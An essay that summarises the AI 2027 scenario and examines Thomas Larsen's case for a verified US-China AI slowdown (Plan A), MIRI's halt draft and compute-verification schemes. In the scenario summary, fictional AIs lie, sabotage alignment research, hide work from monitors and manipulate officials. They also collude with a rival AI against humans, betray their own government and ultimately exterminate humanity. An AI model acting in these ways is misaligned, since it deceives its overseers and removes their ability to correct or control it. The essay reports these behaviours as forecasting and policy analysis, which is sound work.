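# Thomas Larsen on the US-China AI race and international coordination

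## Thomas Larsen and the US-China race in AI 2027

Thomas Larsen is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes long, concrete scenarios about the arrival of advanced AI. He previously did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The Center for AI Policy's *Thomas Larsen* page also lists contract work for OpenAI and work on standards for frontier AI. In The Intelligence Horizon's podcast episode *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027)*, he argued that superintelligent AI is highly likely within our lifetimes and may be only a few years away, and he doubted that anyone would deal with the risks in time.

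Larsen has co-written two scenarios in which relations between the United States and China largely decide how AI turns out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, forecasts a race between the two countries and gives it two endings. It describes what Larsen expected rather than what he wanted. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes the American and Chinese governments acting together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced it as a call to slow the race down, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

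Larsen co-wrote both scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. An Effective Altruism Forum thread on *AI 2040*, the later scenario, lists six authors, with Larsen first.

In AI 2027, superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend, and an AI that lacks them is misaligned. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, often counted in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An intelligence explosion is very fast progress caused by AI systems doing AI research themselves. AI 2027 measures this speed-up with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier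 of 1.5 means that a company using AI does as much algorithmic research in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier excludes gains from adding more chips, which AI 2027 estimates make up about half of current progress.

Larsen and his coauthors wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, scrapping the result and starting again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out the development of advanced AI. They consider the forecast for 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than anything later, and think the leap in 2027 from automated engineer to superhuman AI could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. In November 2025 they added a note to the web version saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level general AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

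### China falls behind, then steals

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. It got them by smuggling banned Taiwanese chips, buying older ones, and making its own, which are about three years behind the frontier. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the leading American one, OpenBrain. Both companies are fictional.

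The General Secretary has long distrusted software companies, but after sustained pressure from hawks in his party he begins to nationalise AI research. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and pool their algorithms, data and chips. The state builds them a vast data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80 percent of new chips. China still keeps falling behind on algorithms, because its weaker models are less help in research. Its intelligence agencies therefore plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to get only one try, so they have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one while OpenBrain improves its security.

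As of late 2026, the lag looks like a better guess than the nationalisation. Forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73 percent chance that China would have a model on the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027, which fits a gap of months. Traders in a small prediction market, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave nationalisation a 9 percent chance. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress because of industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus.

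OpenBrain is more vulnerable to theft than it should be, partly because of the race. In early 2026 its defences would stop only low-priority attacks by capable hackers. Its security team is strong, but the company mostly keeps it from adopting measures that would slow research. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. The company's safety team finds that if Agent-2 somehow escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release the model but continues using it for research.

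In February 2027 China steals the Agent-2 weights. An AI that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, the company's leaders tell the White House, and the President authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has already cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

After the theft, the race begins to constrain safety efforts. A company can spend time on caution without falling behind only as long as its lead lasts, and OpenBrain has just lost much of its lead. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the scenario also says that the theft worsens competitive pressure by shortening the American lead. That lead shrinks from six months in mid-2026 to two months by August 2027.

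### Fewer people who can check the work

OpenBrain responds by automating more of its work. In March 2027 it develops Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because coding is not the only bottleneck and experiments still need compute. Some of the new model's strength comes from "neuralese", a way of reasoning in strings of numbers that is faster and richer than the written English earlier models used, but that humans can't read.

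The safety team tries to align Agent-3 in April and can't tell whether it has succeeded. The team catches the model lying less often as training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check one day of its work. Management argues that the alignment methods seem to work in practice and that doubters must prove otherwise. When staff spot bad behaviour, they patch it without knowing whether they have fixed the cause.

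In May the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, to counter espionage. Some foreigners lose their positions, as do people sympathetic to AI safety, whom officials regard as likely whistleblowers. One spy stays on and keeps passing secrets to Beijing. The episode is a small part of the text, but I think it is the clearest case of fear of China removing people whose job was to worry about the AI.

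### The options of August 2027

By August the White House understands that AIs now dominate AI research. Officials wonder whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent blind and defenceless, and whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. The President asks whether the systems are on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. The administration concludes that it must keep building more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China.

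OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's compute at this point, all American companies together have 70 percent, and China has 10 percent. The government tightens chip export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last spy. It also draws up plans in case the lead shrinks. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry, to give trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain and raise OpenBrain's share of compute to 50 percent. The Pentagon also prepares to physically attack Chinese data centres as a last resort.

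A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that escapes human control and gets agreement on an emergency shutdown system. Diplomats outline an arms control treaty. They note that big data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but their superiors prefer to widen the American lead.

Chinese leaders see the situation in much the same way, but from a weaker position. Their AIs speed up research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 for American AIs. Doves in the leadership suggest another theft, while hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about a treaty, without success. In both endings, as here, the trailing side wants a limit that the leading side sees no need for.

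### Ten people and a two-month lead

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It runs as 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed and makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. It is also misaligned. Training rewarded success at hard tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, rewarded answers that only looked honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 therefore treats honesty as a constraint to work around, and plans to align its successor to itself.

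The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, which suggests the noise may have disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of the model's internal activity show it often thinking about deception and takeover when its work doesn't require it. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and design a more transparent model. Leadership is interested, but DeepCent is two months behind.

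A whistleblower takes the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. Foreign leaders, including China's, demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. Concerned researchers tell the committee that continued use of Agent-4 risks an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the proof is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose America its lead, unless it bombs the Chinese project or signs a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with extra training and closer monitoring.

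The story splits into two versions at the committee's vote. The vote is 6–4 in both but in opposite directions, so two members changing their minds would account for the whole difference.

### The race ending

In the first version, the committee votes to continue, in large part because of the threat from China. The chief executive's compromise also lets members feel that they have acted on the warning. The summary of AI 2027 adds that the people deciding stand to lose a great deal of power if they slow down. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 carries on more carefully.

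Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around a single goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind. The General Secretary fears that America could use its AI to topple his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also made him fear misalignment, so he offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" They now treat a pause as unnecessary because China is further behind, though a month earlier the argument was that China was too close to risk one. It is hard to see what size of lead would have persuaded these people to stop.

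Agent-5 spends the winter earning the trust of officials, who come to rely on its advice for almost everything. In 2028 its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their goals differ, but the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries hand over factories, robots and arms to meet the threat.

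In 2029, after much AI-assisted debate, the two governments agree to end the arms build-up and replace both AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The two superintelligences design it and its hardware together, and the countries swap their chips under international monitoring. The monitors can confirm that the new system is running, but they can't tell that Consensus-1 is a compromise between two misaligned AIs and gives no weight to the people who signed. With no rival left, it waits until its robot economy needs the remaining land, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

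### The slowdown ending

In the second version, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain pauses only a narrow part of its work. It first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, so that they have to write to one another in English. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, quintupling its expertise, and they question isolated copies about past work. Unable to coordinate, the copies contradict one another. The team concludes that Agent-4 has been hiding research that could have exposed it, and OpenBrain shuts it down and puts older models back to work.

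The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. It is still misaligned, but people can follow its reasoning and catch it plotting. It speeds up research progress less than Agent-4 did, by a factor of 20 rather than 70.

OpenBrain loses its lead by taking time for safety work, and the government makes up for this by getting it more chips. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. The competitors' leaders cooperate in exchange for places in the merged project. The consolidation gives OpenBrain time for safety work and leaves a committee of executives and officials in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

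China sees the consolidation as a threat. In December it wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate without agreeing on any of them. Engineers on both sides have been working on ways to verify an agreement, but neither government trusts these methods enough, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in.

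So the race continues, and it keeps compromising safety. DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same flaw as Agent-4. Rebuilding would set it back too far, so it chooses an alignment method that is supposed not to slow it down, and the method fails. On the American side, Safer-2 turns out to be both transparent and aligned. In February 2028, its successor, Safer-3, sets out three options: hold back and let China overtake, race hard, or make a deal. The President chooses to race. Superintelligence arrives in April as Safer-4, only six months after the vote to slow down. Some researchers beg for more time to check it, because AIs wrote most of the safety case, but they don't get it because DeepCent is so close behind.

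A summit in June fails because the two sides can't agree on whose AI to believe. The Americans say that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and ask for its weights so they can prove it. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They do run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has sabotaged them.

In July, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 directly, without its government's knowledge. It admits that it doesn't care about China and wants resources for its own research. Safer-4 represents the stronger side, so it gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for a few percent more, DeepCent-2 will help overthrow the Chinese government. The two AIs hide this bargain from the public behind a decoy peace treaty.

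Enforcement again relies on a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1, whose first duty is to uphold the treaty, and on chips that can run nothing else. Both countries replace their hardware at the same pace. Once most of it has been replaced, a government that wants to cheat would first have to overcome its own infrastructure. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole arrangement, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, the AIs help bring down the Chinese Communist Party in a bloodless coup, and most countries join a world government under obvious American control.

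The name "slowdown" can mislead, because the two governments never negotiate a halt. One company retires one dangerous model while its country continues to race, and two AIs eventually negotiate the treaty, one of them while betraying the state it represents. The treaty's mechanism closely resembles the one in the race ending. People survive in the slowdown ending because Safer-4 happens to be aligned, which its makers could not confirm when they built it.

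Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible. They then looked for the likeliest route from the same branching point to a future in which humans stay in control. They do not offer the resulting slowdown ending as a plan. They think slowing down was the better choice at the vote, but they reject many of the decisions in both branches and call the slowdown ending's assumptions about technical alignment optimistic. They write that this ending depends on luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They add that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar, and invite the companies to publish their own scenarios. They promised to publish policy recommendations later and said these would look quite different. *AI 2040* followed fifteen months later.

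## Why Larsen opposes racing, and why he prefers a managed slowdown to a long halt

When *AI 2040* came out, Larsen told Axios that the world was "on track for this really scary status quo". He wanted the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". He fears an intelligence explosion could take about a year.

Larsen wrote the fuller argument with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo in the AI Futures Project's introduction to the scenario. They don't expect anyone to align superintelligence in the middle of a race, and a country that wins with a misaligned AI won't control what it has built. If the winner does keep control, a few people will hold enormous power. The race could also lead to war before anyone wins it, and in AI 2027 both governments consider starting one. They propose a joint slowdown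 instead, which they call Plan A.

### How much time a race leaves

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave some support to the idea of a fast final stage in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. His warning carries some weight because his company profits from AI progress. But the recent speedup doesn't establish how long the final stage will take. Larsen and his co-authors gave AI 2027 a margin of error wide enough that even a race might leave several years for safety work.

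Some researchers at the leading labs share Larsen's concern about alignment. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when looking for alignment problems in models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to go wrong in instructive ways, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is too short and that making the risk very small will take many years, even if AIs speed up the safety research.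 No experiment has settled who is right, and they may partly be aiming for different levels of risk, since a year could reduce it greatly but still leave more than Lifland would accept.

In an online discussion in November 2025, Larsen described the problem as a curve that plots the chance that alignment succeeds against the years of lead time spent on it. He thought that going from no lead time to years or decades would improve the odds substantially. He and his colleagues were trying to survey researchers they respected about the shape of the curve.

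If alignment fails, it hardly matters who came first. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei forgets this whenever he discusses China, warning that AI could escape human control but then treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei does mention that Chinese projects would run alignment risks. But Amodei adds that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, and his own essay gives reasons to doubt it. He describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack, and says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

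Success at alignment would bring a different danger. Larsen and his co-authors expect that a tiny group, possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of the options those AIs offered would amount to taking over the world. They also expect the winner to have only a small lead. Both claims can be true only if progress near the end is so fast that a rival a few months behind has much weaker AI. If the final stage were slower, several countries or companies would probably reach superintelligence at around the same level, and there would be much less reason to fear a single dictator.

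Fast progress also gives the losing side a reason to strike early. If leaders in Beijing believe that an American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, they have to act before it exists. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Building a large lead can therefore make America less safe, even if the lead would protect it afterwards.

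### The case for keeping the lead

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out the usual reply in four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine it can't control, it can't slow down unless China does, China won't, and therefore America can't slow down. A Brookings podcast episode from the same month raises this dilemma in its title, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

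Amodei accepts much of this reply. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Even if those projects avoided the alignment risks, they could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape its rules, and that their main task is to avoid wasting their existing compute advantage.

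Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what America is supposed to lead in. A better model doesn't produce drones by itself, because someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers. If AI becomes powerful enough to make all of that unimportant, he asks, why assume that the United States will still control it? This is a good question for anyone who wants to race, because a modest lead may not decide much, and a lead large enough to decide everything involves the kind of AI that people are least sure they can control.

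Larsen doesn't deny that a superintelligence run by China would be worse than one run by a democracy. He said in the November 2025 discussion that this wasn't central to his view, and that he would make concessions on it to make alignment more likely to go well. To illustrate this trade with made-up numbers, suppose an aligned superintelligence is worth 100 under American direction and 70 under joint American and Chinese direction, and a misaligned one is worth nothing. If racing gives an even chance of alignment, it is worth 50 at most, and a deal does better once it raises that chance above about 71 percent. This calculation leaves out the possibility that China signs, cheats and wins, so Larsen's position depends heavily on whether anyone can verify compliance with a deal.

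Plan A also depends on China being willing to make a deal. "China won't slow down" can mean that China won't slow down on its own, or that it wouldn't slow down even if America did. Only the second would rule out Plan A.

Beijing's first answer to Amodei was a hostile statement of three sentences, described by Wilkins (2026) in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*. But Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A government could reject that package whatever it thought of a mutual slowdown.

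The signals in November were friendlier. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting gives little more detail. Four days before Trump spoke, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it didn't call for slowing down. Chinese leaders may be starting to share Larsen's worry, but neither the meeting nor the article amounts to an offer to stop.

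### What one side can do alone

A company that pauses alone mostly gives up its place in the race. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary named after Amodei's essay, repeats a press quotation in which Anthropic says that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites an Anthropic report for the same point and adds that a workable pause would need both the United States and China.

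At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a post under his byline alone, but written as "we" for the AI Futures Project, Lifland reported that this would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is so small because staff and their AIs keep improving the methods during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better ones. The figure therefore applies only to this kind of delay, not to every one-sided pause.

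Other measures would do more. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if adopted throughout the intelligence explosion, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

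America can probably take precautions on this scale without losing the race. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety rules people actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's second essay similarly argues that America has enough of an advantage for reasonable caution and has other ways to restrain China. But a tenfold advantage in compute doesn't amount to a ten-year lead, and Lifland thinks America's lead is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary.

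He still wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that America is serious. He thinks the United States should then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S (a decades-long shutdown of frontier development). He would turn to Plan B only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Under Plan B, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

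RAND, an American research institute, would rather put off the choice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would now fund safety research, tools for verifying possible agreements, and security institutions ready for advanced AI. Much of this would help Plan A too. But it is hard to decide when to stop waiting, because if the last stage takes a year, a government that waits for clear evidence may have no time left to negotiate.

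### MIRI's draft agreement

Even if China is willing to coordinate, the two governments still have to decide how much AI development to stop. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI, where Larsen once worked, published a draft agreement that would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Lifland uses this draft as his example of Plan S.

The draft caps any training run at 10^24 operations, about a five-hundredth of the largest runs at the time. Members would gather their chips in declared data centres and let inspectors monitor them. An unmonitored facility could hold no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

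One reader thought 16 chips was too strict and suggested 64. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training typically gets about half of that. Sixteen chips would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest existing runs, but only about four years to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations, or two with the less precise arithmetic that newer training methods use. Sixty-four chips would reach the cap in a quarter of the time. One of the drafters replied that the disagreement came mostly from the cap. Anyone who thinks the cap is set at the right level has reason to worry about small clusters.

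Limits on chips aren't enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. MIRI would also restrict research that contributes to more capable general AI or endangers verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. It thinks governments could enforce this through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. One of the drafters admitted they had no good answers yet about the details.

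Larsen's main objection was that the halt might not last. He said that when he and his colleagues ran a number of wargames of such a halt, it often broke down. Over thirty years, governments and companies would have many chances to leave. He said some measures could make leaving harder, and he strongly supported them.

A defender of MIRI's plan asked how the regimes had broken down. The answer matters because Plan A is also an agreement that two rivals must keep for years. If players left because they stopped trusting the inspectors, a ten-year slowdown has much the same problem, but if they left because the halt went on for so long, the wargames are mainly evidence against MIRI's plan.

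Larsen also objected that the draft would substantially slow safety research. He wants researchers to work with the most capable AIs that people can still control. He thought such AIs could plausibly do work that matters for survival, but he wasn't confident. If the approach failed, he said, Plan A could switch to a longer pause while scientists found ways to enhance human intelligence. Another comment on the draft listed what alignment research needs besides time, including compute, money, talented people, and smarter AIs to study and use as assistants.

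The reply was that MIRI's governing body could allow all this. A government safety team that needed more compute could apply for it, independent researchers could check that the need was real, and the body could commission a data centre. But researchers would have to request an exception each time, whereas Plan A is built around this kind of work. How much that would slow them down depends on how readily the body granted exceptions, and a body whose job is to prevent dangerous AI may not grant many.

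The two sides were closest on how a halt should end. Larsen complained that MIRI had no good exit plan. The defender answered that MIRI also means to build superintelligence eventually, after far more preparation. Its governing body could relax the rules once developers had credible safety cases, meaning reasoned arguments that a system is safe. Larsen asked whether that would just be Plan A again. It more or less would, but this helps the defender as much as Larsen, because the dispute is then about when to restart and on what evidence. Larsen would accept a safety case showing that people can control an AI, even without proof that it is aligned. Sceptics of a managed slowdown tend to think that an AI able to do the hardest safety research would already be too dangerous to trust.

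Politics mattered less to him. He guessed that a shutdown would be a bit harder to sell than Plan A, but he wasn't sure, because Plan A would automate much of the economy before humans hand control to AIs, and a shutdown might appeal more to people who dislike technology. He was very sympathetic to pausing until scientists could enhance human intelligence, and said he would like to do that "in a good world". But he argued that choosing a long halt over Plan A requires believing a very strong version of the claim that current alignment plans are doomed.

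In a later discussion of *AI 2040*, a participant proposed an option between Plan A and a long halt, which would keep much of Plan A but rely mainly on tight limits on the supply of compute. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, and the participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Safety researchers would have more time than under Plan A, and the research they depend on would not be banned, although they would have fewer chips.

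## How the proposed US-China deal would be verified

Plan A puts its tightest limits on algorithms and lets the supply of chips keep growing. Its basic rule is that nobody may start an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. Training resumes in January 2030, once both governments are confident they can prevent the theft of model weights. Companies may then build better models up to a shared ceiling, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

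Larsen and his co-authors want most AI progress to come from compute, because a hidden project can copy an idea much more easily than it can acquire a large number of chips. More compute also lets companies absorb a "safety tax", the extra resources that a safer design needs. For example, the governments could ban neuralese to keep the AI's reasoning readable, and companies could make up for the lost efficiency with larger training runs. The plan has separate measures to address the danger the extra chips would pose if the deal collapsed.

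In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo said that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no world regulator. He compared this with the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs planned together even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to talk constantly, rather than just sign a treaty.

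### Finding the chips

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but isn't one of its listed authors, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the governments would begin with new chips, because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design them and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make them. Both countries would tell the factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that factories and buyers would have to register with the government, and that buyers would need permission to resell.

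Chips already in use are harder to find, though most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. Alexander reports that the team estimates inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. Kokotajlo says about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that a country could declare.

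The owners would then move their chips to licensed sites, which the other country's auditors could visit. These sites would need strong protection against hackers. Eventually the chips would also carry cryptographic software that lets either Washington or Beijing halt their work at any time, with cruder kill switches until that software is ready. Each government could then switch off a large part of the other's economy.

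The verification system would not cover phones and laptops. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, but ordinary processors are a poor substitute because linking many together wastes most of their computing power. Even with AI chips, the largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If production of these devices were on track to roughly double from today's level, governments could cap it or require chips that can't train AI.

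### Watching what they compute

A declared data centre could still run a forbidden experiment, so inspectors also need to know what its chips are doing. Plan A separates inference data centres, which run finished models for customers, from research data centres, which train new ones. An inference data centre may run only approved models. Anyone may send it a request, but only verified model outputs may leave, so nobody can use it to copy the weights.

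The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to monitor existing hardware. Network taps record the data passing between machines. A small, simple device turns each record into a short fingerprint that nobody can later alter undetected. Separate equipment in an isolated room can then repeat some of the declared work and check that the result matches. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors must make sure the devices are wired correctly, but neither side has to trust a chip made by the other.

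Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to get ready. Engineers have already started work on it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures. These are useful tests of the method, but Amodo's single rack is far smaller than a national inventory.

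Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts the timetable. He notes that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, while the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He also objects to "trustless", the plan's term for a deal that works even if each side expects the other to cheat, because he thinks the two countries would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes about the evidence.

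Good engineering can reduce how much each side has to trust the other's hardware, but it can't determine whether an ambiguous training run broke the rules. The timetable could still hold if someone funded the missing work soon. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) invited others to take on some of that work. One of his priorities is a kit that would let existing data centres serve customers but not train models. This could make a deal possible before inspectors can judge every kind of research.

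### How much a country could hide

Larsen and his co-authors estimate that a competent Chinese covert project begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, according to a passage from their covert-project supplement quoted in a discussion on the AI Futures Project post. That range is an 80 percent interval, with a median near 0.5 percent. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently, and it includes only chips diverted without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. One of the scenario's authors thinks a covert American project could probably divert about as much, though the team has studied that case less closely.

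The authors assume that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. The hidden project would have half a percent of the total, or 1 million, which is about a hundredth of the compute available to open research. Larsen's best guess in the AI Futures Project post is that ten times less research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation held for another factor of ten, the hidden project would be 36 times slower, so an explosion that would otherwise take one year would take 36 years.

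That is a rough extrapolation, and it leaves out whatever the hidden project learns from everyone else. Alexander starts from the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors don't find and reports the team's estimate as somewhat more than a decade. Either figure explains why the authors think a small hidden stock is tolerable for ten years but don't want the slowdown to last fifty.

Growth in legal compute makes the inspectors' job harder. Suppose the total grows a hundredfold, from 200 million H100-equivalents to 20 billion. A hidden stock of 1 million would fall from 0.5 percent of the total to 0.005 percent. To rule out a stock of that size, inspectors would have to account for 99.995 percent of all chips. If they could account for only 99 percent, the missing 1 percent would be 200 million H100-equivalents, as much as the world had at the start.

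Inspectors have an advantage with new chips because they can follow them from the factory. But they would have to be extremely thorough, since diverting one chip in 20,000 would double the hidden stock. The proposal relies on verification tools improving as the number of chips grows. It projects that by 2040, lie detectors and auditing methods that reveal violations without exposing private data will make inspectors very confident that no covert project exists. Larsen wants both technologies developed faster, preferably in the open so that no single government or company can capture them.

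A covert project can win only if it stays hidden and moves fast enough. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog quotes the authors' estimate that the chance of this is below 10 percent in one version of the story. One author separately gives about 20 percent for Plan A in general, including cases in which the covert project is only on course to overtake the others and forces them to respond. The reader objects that cheating could benefit China even if the project never wins, because the deal would slow America in the meantime. But China would get that benefit by complying with the deal. A covert project would add to it only if the project had a real chance of success, and its discovery would put the deal at risk.

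### Research in public

Monitoring can confirm that a company ran the experiment it declared, but someone still has to judge whether the experiment is safe. The proposed solution is total research transparency, in which companies publish frontier training code and algorithms but keep model weights secret. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes how a research data centre would do both.

Each centre keeps two stores of information. One holds the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details, and no human can look at it directly. The other holds code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone may ask for material from the second store, and everything that leaves the building goes into a public database. Members of the public can buy compute at the centre and run experiments on partially trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

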